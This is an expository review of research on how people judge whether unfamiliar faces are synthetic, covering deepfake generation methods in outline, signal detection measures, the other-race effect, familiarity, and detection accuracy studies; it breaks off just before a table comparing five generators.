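# Human verification of synthetic faces when the viewer does not know the person or the group depicted

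## What is a reviewer asked to judge when a face may be synthetic?

A synthetic face is an image or video of a face that artificial intelligence has made or altered. It may show someone who does not exist, or a real person doing something they never did. Synthetic faces, commonly called deepfakes, first drew wide attention in 2017, when a Reddit user released fake pornographic videos of celebrities (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025, *Face Deepfakes*).

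Content moderators, fact-checkers and ordinary users who flag posts all have to make authenticity judgements, deciding whether a face is a genuine recording or synthetic, mostly for people they have never seen. People recognise faces they know well but are poor at telling strangers apart, especially strangers from a group they saw little of growing up. Telling a stranger's photograph from a synthetic one is a different task, so people are not necessarily poor at that too.

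### Three kinds of material, and how generators make them

Technical surveys sort face manipulation by method. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, list four types: synthesis of a whole face, face swapping, the editing of attributes such as hair colour, and reenactment, which animates one person's face with another's movements. A reviewer will find it more useful to ask how much of the picture is real. An invented person has no real counterpart. A new image of a real person puts them in a scene that no camera recorded. An altered recording is genuine footage in which software has replaced the face, or only the lips, and left the room and clothes as the camera recorded them.

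Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, point out that an invented face needs only sound anatomy and photographic quality, since viewers have no expectation of how it should look. A synthetic image of a real person must also look the way that person plausibly could. But this matters only to viewers who know the person, so for everyone else, judging a synthetic image of a real stranger is much the same visual task as judging an image of an invented face.

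The AI model that produces a synthetic face is called its generator. Most experiments using faces of invented people have relied on generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks. One turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of these images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each is a photograph. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and adjusting the image-making network to cause more. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator gives an image x the probability p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data is how densely real photographs cluster around x and p_g is the same for the network's images. In the ideal case,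 training ends when the two densities match, and the discriminator then gives every image a probability of one half. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which no actual GAN has.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, the best-known GAN for faces. StyleGAN converts 512 random numbers into an intermediate code and feeds that code into every layer. The coarse layers set pose and face shape, the middle layers set finer facial features, and the last layers set mainly colour. Separately added noise places individual hairs and freckles. The same paper released Flickr-Faces-HQ, the photo collection from which many later experiments took their real faces. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which corrected several characteristic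 blemishes and became the standard generator in studies of human viewers. Its users typically cannot specify a face's age or background, because the random numbers determine them.

Diffusion models work differently, as Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models*. In training, software adds a random amount of noise to a photograph and a network predicts that noise; the training error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of what the network predicts until a picture remains. A caption can steer this process. At each step the network predicts the noise with and without the caption, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which takes less computation, and expand it at the end.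 Kramer and colleagues used ChatGPT, which at the time passed the user's description to a diffusion model called DALL·E. They reasoned that DALL·E, trained on captioned pictures from the internet, might have learned enough about famous people to depict them individually. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) classifies the newer image generator in GPT-5 separately, as a multimodal language model.

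A face swap alters existing footage, for example by putting a politician's face on an actor. The original method, as Li and colleagues describe it, trains one encoder to compress a frame of either man into a short code, and two decoders to rebuild a face from that code, one for the politician and one for the actor. Because the encoder is trained on both men, the code comes to represent what varies in both, such as expression and pose, while each decoder supplies one man's features. The forger then runs the actor's frames through the encoder and the politician's decoder, which produces the politician's face with the actor's expressions. Software blends this face into the actor's footage, matching colour and lighting. This method needed new training for every pair of people, but some later ones, built on GANs or diffusion models, do not. Lip synchronisation changes less of the face. *Cyber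 Vaccine for Deepfake Immunity* (2023) defines it as matching a target's lip movements to an audio track, so everything above the mouth can be authentic.

### One video, three questions

A moderator might receive a forty-second video from another country in which a man at a lectern announces that polling stations in his province will close at noon. The caption names him as the deputy governor, whom the moderator has never seen. The video could have been produced in quite different ways, and she may have to answer up to three questions about it: whether it is synthetic, whose face it shows (an identity judgement), and whether the announcement took place.

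| What the video is | Synthetic? | The deputy governor's face? | Did he announce this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recording of the announcement | No | Yes | Yes |
| A recording from the previous election, newly captioned | No | Yes | Not for this election |
| A recording of some other man | No | No | The video is no evidence either way |
| Real footage of him, with the lips matched to a cloned voice | Yes | Yes | No |
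| His face swapped onto an actor | Yes | Yes | No |
| His office's own lip-synchronised translation of a real speech | Yes | Yes | Yes, in another language |
| An invented man | Yes | No | The video is no evidence either way |

So the announcement may be true even if the moderator judges the footage synthetic, and footage she judges genuine may still be old or show the wrong man. She can partly check his identity by comparing the footage with an official portrait. Psychologists call this face matching, which means deciding whether two images seen together show the same person. A match would reassure her more than it should, because a good face swap or a lip-synchronised video would also match the portrait. She can learn almost nothing from the face about whether the announcement took place, so she needs a second recording or a call to the electoral office.

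Experiments usually ask only about authenticity. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed each face for 2.75 seconds and asked whether it was "of a real person" or "artificially synthesized". That wording works for invented people, but both answers would be true of a synthetic picture of a real person, such as the deputy governor. Kramer and colleagues, whose images included celebrities, instead asked whether the image was a real photo or computer-generated.

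Ivory and colleagues think authenticity and identity judgements probably draw on partly different mental processes. Recognising someone depends on a stable memory built over repeated encounters, whereas spotting a synthetic face may depend on noticing artefacts and statistical oddities. They infer this from earlier literature, as their own experiment compared faces with voices and did not test identity. They also cite a correlation between face recognition ability and the detection of synthetic faces, which suggests some overlap.

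### Familiar faces and "groups"

A familiar face is one the viewer has seen often and in varied conditions, in person or in the media. The variety matters because, according to Kramer and colleagues, people form a stable representation of a person they know, which lets them recognise that person even in a poor image. An unfamiliar face is one the viewer has never seen, or has seen too little to form such a representation. The same face can therefore be familiar to one viewer and unfamiliar to another. Half the province may know the deputy governor on sight while the moderator does not, and studying his official portrait for ten minutes will do little to make him familiar. In experiments, "familiar" often means famous. Kramer and colleagues used 100 international celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, who are a convenient stand-in for well-known faces but have been photographed far more than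 any provincial politician.

"Group" in this research mostly means race, as labelled by researchers or a questionnaire, and sometimes age or gender. *Rapid saccadic categorization of other-race faces* describes race as a socially constructed category based on visible traits such as skin tone and eye shape. The labels are coarse, and those for faces and viewers do not always match. Ivory and colleagues sorted their faces into Black, East Asian, South Asian and White, but the recruitment platform's labels for their 172 viewers had a single "Asian" category. It is therefore impossible to tell from the labels alone whether an Asian viewer belonged to the same group as an East Asian face. Guo and colleagues also used a single Asian category for viewers, alongside White and Black. An invented person has no ancestry, so the label on a synthetic face can only record how it looks or what the prompt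 specified.

Racial labels mainly leave out experience. The usual explanations of the other-race effect, people's tendency to recognise faces of their own racial group more accurately, depend on which faces a person has seen, and a racial label is a rough proxy for that. A moderator raised in Lagos and a deputy governor from the Ethiopian highlands would both count as Black, though the moderator may have grown up seeing few faces like the deputy governor's. A White viewer from a mixed neighbourhood gets the same label as one from a village where everybody was White.

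Nieves Delgado (2022) raises a more basic objection in *Race and statistics in facial recognition*, arguing from published work and interviews with experts that researchers treat variety in appearance as racial difference, and that their statistics then seem to confirm the categories they began with. This doesn't settle whether viewers perform differently on faces with different labels, but it is a good reason to read "own-race" in an experiment as "given the same racial label as the viewer".

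### Sensitivity and response bias

Researchers score authenticity judgements with two measures from signal detection theory. Suppose every face gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Synthetic faces give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from real and synthetic faces overlap, so the viewer has to set a threshold and call every face above it synthetic. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two average impressions in units of their spread. A d′ of zero means the viewer performs at chance. Response bias, usually written c, describes where the viewer has set the threshold.

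Take a viewer who calls 70% of synthetic faces synthetic, and 40% of real faces too. If synthetic faces count as the signal, 70% is the hit rate and 40% the false-alarm rate. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the value that has that proportion of the area under a standard normal curve to its left. z is 0.524 for 70% and −0.253 for 40%, so d′ is about 0.78. The same two z values give a c of about −0.14, which indicates a slight bias towards answering "synthetic".

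If half the faces were synthetic, this viewer would be right 65% of the time. A more trusting viewer might call only 20% of synthetic faces and 5% of real ones synthetic. Her d′ is 0.80, so she separates the two kinds of face about as well as the first viewer, yet she would be right only 57.5% of the time. *Perception of Arm Position in Three-Dimensional Space*, a paper on a different sense, favors d′ over percentage correct because bias can greatly influence the percentage. The percentage also depends on how many of the images are synthetic. If one in a hundred is, which may be closer to what a moderator sees, the first viewer is right about 60% of the time and the trusting one about 94%. Somebody who answers "real" every time is right 99% of the time but detects no synthetic faces.

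An average can also hide two very different error rates. When Kramer and colleagues showed people invented faces from ChatGPT mixed with photographs, overall accuracy was 43%, only slightly below chance. Their statistical model estimated accuracy at 62% for the photographs and 20% for the synthetic faces.

The sign of c depends on which faces a researcher counts as the signal. If real faces are the signal, the viewer from the worked case has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. Her answers and her d′ of 0.78 are unchanged, but her c is now +0.14. Published papers also differ in which faces they count as the signal. Ivory and colleagues report a c of −0.24 and Kramer and colleagues a c of +0.51, and both values describe a bias towards "real" despite their opposite signs.

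### Face space

Much of the theory in this field is based on a model called face space. Each face is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as the distance between the eyes. The average of all the faces a person has seen lies at the centre, with typical faces close to it and distinctive ones towards the edge. In this model, distinctive faces are easier to recognise because they have few near neighbours with which they could be confused. *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity* describes how the model represents race, with faces of the viewer's own race filling the region around the average and those of another race clustered some distance away.

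*Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception* found some evidence of the crowding in face spaces reconstructed from the brain activity of East Asian and White participants. Faces of the participants' own race lay farther apart than other-race faces, as predicted, but only by 2.78% for the East Asian group and 1.44% for the White group. *How familiarity warps representation in the face space* proposes that a face the viewer knows personally takes up more room than its position would suggest, which would make it easier to tell from its neighbours.

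Researchers have applied the model to authenticity judgements because of how GANs behave. StyleGAN generates faces from its own space of codes, and Karras and colleagues describe a common setting, the truncation trick, that avoids the extreme regions of that space. This reduces variety and pulls the output towards an average face. Some psychologists suspect that this averageness explains AI hyperrealism, the finding that viewers judge some synthetic faces real more often than they do photographs. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* summarises the idea that such faces mislead people by seeming more average and more familiar. Ivory and colleagues are doubtful, and cite newer work in which closeness to the average did not reliably predict how real a synthetic face looked. The idea is difficult to test, partly because each viewer's face space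 has its own centre. Software measures how typical a face is against the average of some collection of photographs, which may be far from the centre for a moderator who grew up among other faces.

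## Why are strangers' faces, and faces from other groups, hard to tell apart?

Matching a frame of the forty-second video to the deputy governor's official portrait is hard when the moderator doesn't know him, even though she can see both pictures at once and doesn't have to rely on memory. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, put the usual error rate at 10% to 20% under the best laboratory conditions, with two sharp photographs taken on the same day, both showing the face from the front with a neutral expression. Viewers do worse when the photographs were taken months apart, when one is blurred or comes from an identity document, and when they have many pairs to compare.

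Bindemann and colleagues then tested the effect of time pressure. In one experiment, 40 students each matched 200 pairs of faces while a dial showed whether they were keeping up with a target pace, which either sped up from ten seconds a pair to two or slowed down from two to ten. Time pressure lowered accuracy, though the pace at which accuracy began to fall varied between eight seconds a pair and two. The students also became more inclined to answer "same person" as the session went on, whether the pace was speeding up or slowing down. A reviewer who did the same would let more impostors through late in a shift.

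### Passport officers

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested whether professionals match strangers' faces better than students, who rarely have to do it. They studied 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who compare people with their photographs as part of the job. The officers had worked there for eight and a half years on average, and all but three had taken a short course that taught them to break a face into parts and compare each part.

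For the live test, 34 students acted as applicants. A student handed an officer a numbered card. The officer typed in the number, and for ten seconds a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. The students could not see which photograph was on the screen, so their behavior could not reveal the answer. The 30 officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones, or about two impostors per officer.

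Those conditions made the task easier than it is at a real passport counter. The genuine photographs were only days old, while those in passports may be many years old. The experimenters also had to choose each impostor from 17 students of the same sex, whereas a criminal can look for a document whose owner resembles him, or change his appearance to match the photograph.

White and colleagues could not bring the applicants back for untrained people to judge, so they compared officers with students in a separate test two years later. In that test, 27 officers and 38 university students each judged 84 pairs of photographs on a screen. The officers took much longer to decide but were no more accurate overall. They did slightly better in one of the four conditions, when a new photograph and an official document photograph showed the same person. Thirty officers also took the Glasgow Face Matching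 Test, a standard test, and averaged 79.2%. The published norm is 81.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. They may not know that the task is hard, because people find it easy to recognise friends. Accuracy varied widely among the officers. Some made no errors, while others scored below 70% where guessing would give 50%. Psychologists call people with exceptionally high scores on such tests super-recognisers.

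### How people learn a face

Lighting, angle, lens, expression, haircut and age can differ between two photographs of one person and match between photographs of two people. To match faces, a viewer therefore has to judge whether the differences could occur in one person or mean that there are two. The leading explanation for why this is hard with strangers is that each person's face varies in its own way, and viewers learn the range of that variation only by seeing the person many times. Kho (2025), in *Own- and other-race face learning in high and low variability*, cites evidence that a change of angle, lighting or expression can be enough to impair recognition of an unfamiliar face.

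The photograph test in Sydney fits this account. Officers and students together were right 89.4% of the time when two pictures showed different people, but only 70.9% of the time when they showed the same person at different times. White and colleagues point out that a document photograph grows less like its owner over the years but no more like anybody else. In the live test, however, the genuine photographs were recent, and officers accepted impostors more often than they turned away genuine applicants. So variation in a person's appearance explains why viewers mistake pictures of one stranger for pictures of different people, but it is less useful for explaining why they mistake two strangers for the same person.

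Viewers may also compare strangers' faces differently from friends' faces. In *Unfamiliar faces are not faces*, Megreya and Burton found a very strong correlation between how well people matched unfamiliar faces upright and how well they matched the same faces upside down. Since turning a face upside down disrupts ordinary recognition, this suggests that viewers compare two strangers much as they would compare any two complicated patterns. Nobody has yet developed this into a full theory. *Understanding face matching* notes that many influences on accuracy are known, but that there has been little progress in explaining how viewers match unfamiliar faces. It treats familiarity as a continuum, with well-known faces at one end.

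### How large is the other-race effect?

In 1971 five White witnesses identified five Black men as participants in a robbery and murder in Tallahassee, Florida. Juries convicted two of the men, partly on coerced confessions, before investigators working for the defence found the actual robbers. At one of the trials the defence called a psychologist to testify about identification across racial lines, but the court refused to hear him, partly because hardly any research existed. Meissner and Brigham (2001) recount this case in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, then pool the research that followed, which comprised 39 articles with 91 separate samples and 4,996 participants.

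Most of these experiments used the same kind of memory test. Participants looked at a set of faces, then saw a longer series that mixed those faces with new ones, and answered "old" or "new" for each. The odds that participants would recognise a face they had seen were 1.4 times as high if it belonged to their own race. The odds that they would mistake a new face for one they had seen were 1.56 times as high if it belonged to another race. Participants therefore made both kinds of error more often with other-race faces. A greater tendency to answer "old" to those faces could not explain this, because it would have made participants miss fewer of the ones they had seen. On measures that combine both error rates, such as d′, the own-race advantage averaged 0.82 standard deviations.

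The advantage varied a lot around that average. It was larger when participants had less time to study each face, and larger for White participants (1.06 standard deviations) than for Black participants (0.66). It also shrank from 1.35 in studies from the 1970s to 0.64 in those from the 1990s. *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect*, by Töredi, Mansour and colleagues, describes a newer meta-analysis by Lee and Penrod of 234 studies and 24,937 people. Lee and Penrod's overall estimate was similar, and White participants again showed the larger effect.

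White participants made up more than half of the samples in both meta-analyses, so the pooled figures mostly describe them. Töredi and colleagues argue that the effect may be less general than it looks, because so much research tested members of a majority on the faces of a minority. In Stelter (2023), which reports six studies with 2,660 participants, White Americans and White Germans remembered White faces better than Black or Middle Eastern ones, but Black Americans remembered White faces as well as Black faces or better. A Black American reviewer may therefore have no disadvantage with White strangers.

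But the moderator with the portrait is matching faces, and most of these studies tested memory. An other-race effect that arose only in memory would not affect her. Kokje, Bindemann and Megreya (2018), in *Cross-race correlations in the abilities to match unfamiliar faces*, note that the effect persists when both images stay in view, which suggests a difficulty in perceiving the faces. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, found it in a matching task and in a sorting task, where participants sort shuffled photographs into one pile per person. Participants made fewer piles, and fewer errors, with own-race faces. An extra pile means that the participant has mistaken one person for two. The other-race effect thus seems to include the same difficulty people have with strangers in general, which is recognizing that varied photographs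 show the same person.

Some of the matching evidence is weaker than it appears. Ritchie, Cartledge and Kramer (2024) observe that several studies did not test viewers of each race on faces of each race. If an experimenter tests only White viewers and they do worse on Black faces, the Black pairs may have been harder because the photographs were poorer or the people in them looked more alike. The experimenter can rule this out only by also testing Black viewers on the same pairs.

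### Experience and social categorisation

Meissner and Brigham found little support for the popular explanation that the faces of some groups are more alike. One study they cite measured Japanese, Black and White faces and found no difference between the groups in how much their faces varied. Prejudice does not directly account for the effect either. Across 14 samples, the correlation between racial attitudes and memory for other-race faces was practically zero, although people with more prejudiced attitudes reported less contact with other groups.

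Two accounts are still debated. According to the perceptual-experience account, telling faces apart is a skill people acquire for the faces they see. The features that best distinguish faces may differ between groups, so a viewer who has learned what to look for in one group may look for the wrong things in another. This would explain why other-race faces are clustered together in face space. As evidence, Meissner and Brigham mention that White basketball fans recognised Black faces better than White people who did not follow the game. Most professional players in the United States are Black, and fans have reason to tell them apart.

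According to the social-categorisation account, viewers notice that a face belongs to another group and then do not study the individual closely. Singh (2021), who reviews the theories in a meta-analysis of contact, distinguishes two forms of the idea. In one, the marks of race draw attention away from the details that identify the person. In the other, the viewer lacks the motivation to look closely. Singh describes an experiment in which participants saw only faces of their own race, some labelled as students at their own school and some as students at another. They remembered the supposed schoolmates better, which differences in visual experience cannot explain. In another experiment, telling participants to attend to what distinguished each face of another race reduced the other-race effect and sometimes removed it.

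In *Memory for diverse faces in a racially attentive context*, Marsh, Revenaugh and colleagues (2021) varied how obvious a face's race was. White students in California remembered typical White faces better than typical Asian, Black and Latino faces, by 1.24 units of d′. When the other-race faces were less typical of their group, the gap halved to 0.62. Marsh and colleagues take this as a sign that a face gets more individual attention when its category is unclear. But less typical faces may also be closer to the White faces these students knew best, so the experience account would also predict a smaller gap. White students who had to name the race of every face showed a larger effect for Black faces than students who did not, which is harder to explain by experience, although the two groups took part in separate experiments.

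Wang and colleagues give a different argument against group bias. In their tasks, the people who did best with own-race faces also did best with other-race faces, which suggests that both use the same perceptual processes. This is good evidence against the idea that people use a wholly different method for other groups, but weaker evidence against the idea that they pay less attention to them. If everybody paid a little less attention to other-race faces, all scores would fall by a similar amount and the same people would still score highest.

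Different accounts may hold in different societies. In *A critical period for faces*, McKone, Wan and colleagues (2019) report that neither prejudice nor instructions to attend to individuals made any difference to the effect among Asian and White students of similar social standing in Australia. They suggest that motivation adds to the effect in societies where the groups differ sharply in status, such as the United States, and that elsewhere experience is enough.

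### When contact helps

If experience matters, people who have more contact with another group should recognise its faces better, but the measured relationship is weak. Meissner and Brigham estimated that contact explained about 2% of the differences between people in the size of the effect. Twenty years later, Singh's meta-analysis gives a correlation of −0.15, which again means that contact explains about 2% of the differences. One reason may be that questionnaires measure contact badly. A person can attend a mixed school with segregated classes, or share a workplace where all the managers are White and all the workers Black, and rarely need to tell members of the other group apart. Singh found the strongest relationship in studies that manipulated contact experimentally, and some evidence that contact in childhood matters more.

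McKone and colleagues focused on the age at which people have contact with other races. They tested 373 people at Australian universities, in four samples: White students, Asian students raised in the West, Asian students who had moved to Australia as adults, and students of British descent tested on faces of more southern European appearance. In most places, people who had many other-race classmates as children still have many other-race acquaintances as adults, so the effects of childhood and adult contact can't be separated. In these samples, childhood and adult contact were only loosely related.

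Participants took versions of the Cambridge Face Memory Test. In each version, they learned six faces and then tried to pick them out of sets of three, shown without hair and in new views and lighting. The other-race effect was a participant's score on own-race faces minus their score on other-race faces. Participants also estimated how many of their friends, classmates and neighbours belonged to each group at ages 5 to 12, at ages 12 to 18, and at present.

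Contact in primary school was clearly associated with a smaller effect. All 20 correlations ran in the predicted direction, and 13 were individually significant. In simulations with no true relationship, such a pattern appeared less than once in a million runs. For contact in adulthood, 10 of 29 correlations ran opposite to the prediction, and the overall pattern was compatible with chance (p = 0.119). The Asian students who had moved to Australia as adults had been there for between one month and five years, and those who had been there longest did no better. The evidence for contact in the teenage years was intermediate (p = 0.063). Whether people had known members of the other group as friends or only as neighbours made no difference at any age. With enough contact in primary school the effect disappeared, and McKone and colleagues cite similar findings for Korean children adopted by French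 families between the ages of three and nine.

They compare this with learning a language. A child who moves to France picks up French with a good accent, while an adult usually needs lessons and keeps a foreign accent. Adults can get better at telling other-race faces apart, but they need explicit training with feedback over several thousand trials.

The study's main weakness is that participants had to remember the make-up of their primary school class. McKone and colleagues reasonably reply that if people had guessed at their past contact from how well they recognise other-race faces now, this should have distorted their answers for every age, not just for primary school. The claim about adults needs more caution, because the participants' average age was 21 and few had been adults for long. The study therefore provides little evidence about a moderator who has lived in another country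 for twenty years. Wang and colleagues also found a smaller effect among Asian participants who had spent longer in the UK, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that contact after age twelve makes no difference.

Malaysia looks like a natural test of the experience account, since about half its people are Malay, a quarter Chinese and 7% Indian. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, tested 71 Malaysian students from these groups and 23 British exchange students. Participants studied 32 faces for five seconds each and later had to recognise them with a different expression. An oval mask hid hair, ears and the outline of the face. The Malaysians still showed an own-race advantage. Chinese and Malay participants both recognised their own group's faces better than each other's or White faces. The advantage was weaker among Indian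 participants. All the groups did fairly well on the Indian faces, but raters later judged those faces unusually distinctive, so the results for them are weak evidence about own-race bias.

Participants' reports of their contact with other groups did not predict the size of the effect. This may be only weak evidence against the experience account, because the students led quite separate lives. On a scale from one to five, Chinese participants rated their contact with Chinese people at 4.60 and with Malay people at 2.49. The questionnaire covered the amount and quality of contact, but not the age at which it took place. With about two dozen people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest relationship. It shows that living in a diverse country is not enough to make people recognise everyone equally well, but it did not test the effect of a childhood in a truly mixed classroom.

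Wong and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 91 new participants, this time leaving the hair and outline visible. The own-race advantage disappeared because participants did about as well as before on own-race faces and much better on many of the other-race faces. This suggests that people rely on hair and face shape when they cannot use the eyes, nose and mouth well. Doing so would help the moderator only if the deputy governor wore his hair in the video as he does in the portrait. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have remembered hairstyles instead of faces.

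### What the viewer sees

The University of Toronto's *Brain activity, AI reveal why people struggle to recognize faces* describes two studies in which researchers tried to picture how other-race faces look to East Asian and White participants. In one, participants rated how similar faces were, and the researchers used a GAN to turn the ratings into images of the faces as each person seemed to perceive them. The images of own-race faces were closer to the originals, while other-race faces came out looking more average. In the other study, which found the slight crowding of other-race faces in brain activity, the researchers reconstructed faces from electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) during the first 600 milliseconds after a face appeared. The reconstructed other-race faces looked younger and more expressive than the real ones.

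One of the researchers calls the results striking, but the difference in brain responses was slight. The timing indicates that the effect begins while people are looking at a face, well before they have to remember it. It does not show which of the two accounts is right, because a viewer could also notice a face's race and lose interest in its details within 600 milliseconds.

### Familiarity compared with race

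Most of the research described so far varies either how well the viewer knows a face or whether the viewer and the person pictured share a race. Zhou, Burton and Jenkins (2021), in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, varied both. Black and White students at a British university looked at 64 faces, made up of 16 Black celebrities, 16 White celebrities, and 32 Black and White people who were not famous. They then saw 128 faces and decided whether each had been in the first set. Afterwards they looked through all the faces again and marked those they had known before the experiment, so "familiar" meant familiar to that student. One group saw the same photograph of each person both times, while another saw a new photograph in the test. Each analysis covered 60 students.

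| Sensitivity (d′) | Own-race faces | Other-race faces |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, same photograph | 3.13 | 2.87 |
| Unfamiliar, same photograph | 2.19 | 1.92 |
| Familiar, new photograph | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| Unfamiliar, new photograph | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Familiarity and race both mattered, but familiarity mattered far more. With the same photograph, familiarity made a difference of 0.94 in d′ and race a difference of 0.26. With a new photograph, the differences were 1.79 and 0.35. Familiarity therefore had about three and a half to five times the effect of race. Zhou and colleagues describe the gap as tenfold and thirtyfold because they compare the variance each factor explained, which was 33% against 3% with the same photograph and 60% against 2% with a new one. Those ratios make the gap look larger than it is, because variance grows with the square of a difference. With a new photograph, students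 who knew a face of another race did much better (d′ of 2.20) than students who saw a stranger of their own race (0.76).

The results with new photographs are also the most direct support here for the idea that people have to learn how each face varies. When the picture changed, students' accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on familiar faces, from 94% to 87%, and by 21 points on unfamiliar faces, to 60%, where guessing gives 50%. When shown a new picture of an own-race stranger they had studied less than an hour before, students recognised the person only 40% of the time.

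The exact ratio is only a rough guide. The familiar faces were celebrities', and anyone who recognises an actor can remember the name as well as the face. The racial contrast was milder, because Black and White students at the same British university see each other every day. People who had hardly ever seen a face of the other group might show a larger race effect, but it would have to be several times larger to match the effect of familiarity.

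Zhou and colleagues also asked the students to guess how well other people would do. With the same photographs, students expected others to be 14 percentage points better on faces of their own race than on faces of another race, but the actual difference was 4 points. Anyone choosing reviewers by intuition would probably give too much weight to whether a reviewer shares the race of the people depicted, and too little to whether the reviewer knows them.

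### From identity to authenticity

All of these experiments used real people's faces and tested judgements of identity. Judgements of authenticity may depend more on artefacts, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way, which do not help identify anyone. The moderator could be unable to match the man at the lectern with the portrait and still notice that his lips move out of time with his voice.

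There are reasons to expect the other-race effect to influence judgments of synthetic faces, but they predict different results. If viewers take in less detail from other-race faces, they may miss small flaws, which would lower their sensitivity to synthetic faces. If faces of a kind they rarely see look slightly odd to them, they may call too many genuine photographs synthetic, which would change their response bias more than their sensitivity. If they pay more attention to hair and outline, as the Malaysian results suggest, they may be more likely to notice the edge where software has blended a swapped face into real footage.

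People who do well at one kind of identity judgement don't reliably do well at another. White and colleagues note that memory for faces only weakly predicts the ability to match them. Among the 28 passport officers who took both the Glasgow test and the live test, those with high Glasgow scores were better at catching impostors but no better at accepting genuine applicants, though nearly all the officers did well on the genuine ones. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusion to memory for faces. It is even less certain that any of these results extend to judging whether a face is real, and testing that requires experiments that mix photographs with synthetic faces.

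## How well do people tell synthetic strangers from photographs?

Suppose the account that posted the forty-second video has a profile picture of a young woman, and the moderator suspects she does not exist. Nobody can be familiar with an invented person, so the moderator has only the picture to go on. Most experiments on authenticity judgements put viewers in much the same position. They show viewers still portraits, usually half of them synthetic, and ask whether each is "real" or "synthetic", so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

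### The 2022 result and the pooled averages

In the often-cited paper *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 people 128 faces each, a mixture of StyleGAN2 faces and photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ. Participants were right 48.2% of the time, no better than guessing. Another 223 people rated the synthetic faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the photographs, so a trustworthy-looking face is not evidence that the person exists.

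Two meta-analyses help show how typical that result is. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 137 results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants, but it combined images with video, audio and text, so its overall average is of little use for judging performance on faces. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) covered only still pictures of faces. Across 51 experiments with 13,197 people, accuracy averaged 56.1%, which is reliably better than chance but only about six more correct answers per hundred than guessing would give. Results varied a great deal between experiments, as the recent ones show.

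### Recent experiments, from 43% to 89%

The lowest score, 43%, comes from the first experiment by Kramer and colleagues. They gave ChatGPT 96 of the photographs that Nightingale and Farid had used and told it to invent a new person for each one, with the same gender, ethnicity, background and lighting. Because ChatGPT's pictures were cleaner than the photographs, the experimenters adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each picture by hand until it looked more like its photograph. The 110 participants judged 48 photographs and 48 synthetic faces with no time limit.

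The participants' average d′ was −0.50. A negative value means that they responded to some difference between the synthetic faces and the photographs but misinterpreted it, so they called the synthetic faces real more often than they did the photographs. They judged 58% of the photographs to be real, which implies that they correctly identified about 28% of the synthetic faces. The 62% and 20% from the statistical model are estimates for a typical participant looking at a typical face, and such estimates tend to be further from 50% than the raw averages.

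Kramer and colleagues also compared their participants with Nightingale and Farid's on the same 96 photographs. Both groups tended to mistake the same photographs for synthetic faces (r = 0.66). Some genuine photographs apparently look fake, so the people in them could be suspected repeatedly.

Ivory and colleagues showed 172 participants, all aged 18 to 30, 20 photographs and 20 synthetic faces made with Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants were right 65.5% of the time, although they saw each face for under three seconds. They judged 74% of the photographs and 43% of the synthetic faces to be real. The paper reports these rates as 36.8% and 21.3% because it calculates them as shares of all 40 trials, not of the 20 trials for each type of face. About one participant in eight did no better than chance.

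Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found almost the same accuracy with very different pictures. They matched photographs of White adults from a research database with faces from a commercial website, converted all the images to greyscale, and cropped each face to an oval without hair or ears. Their 54 participants correctly classified 64.9% of the synthetic faces and 64.7% of the photographs. By then, the participants had already seen every face twice, once to rate its attractiveness and once in a memory test.

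Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, reported a much higher average accuracy, 85.2%, among 1,664 adults who took an online test for fun. The synthetic portraits came from Google's Imagen 3 and from ChatGPT, which by then generated images itself rather than through DALL·E. Participants on phones correctly identified 88% of the Imagen portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT ones. The volunteers found the test through social media and online communities, and may well have been more interested in AI than most people.

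Guo and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested five generators with the same procedure. They randomly assigned each of 524 people to one generator. Before any training, each person judged ten faces one at a time, then picked the photograph out of each of ten pairs. The table gives average accuracy for each generator, combining the two groups that later received different training.

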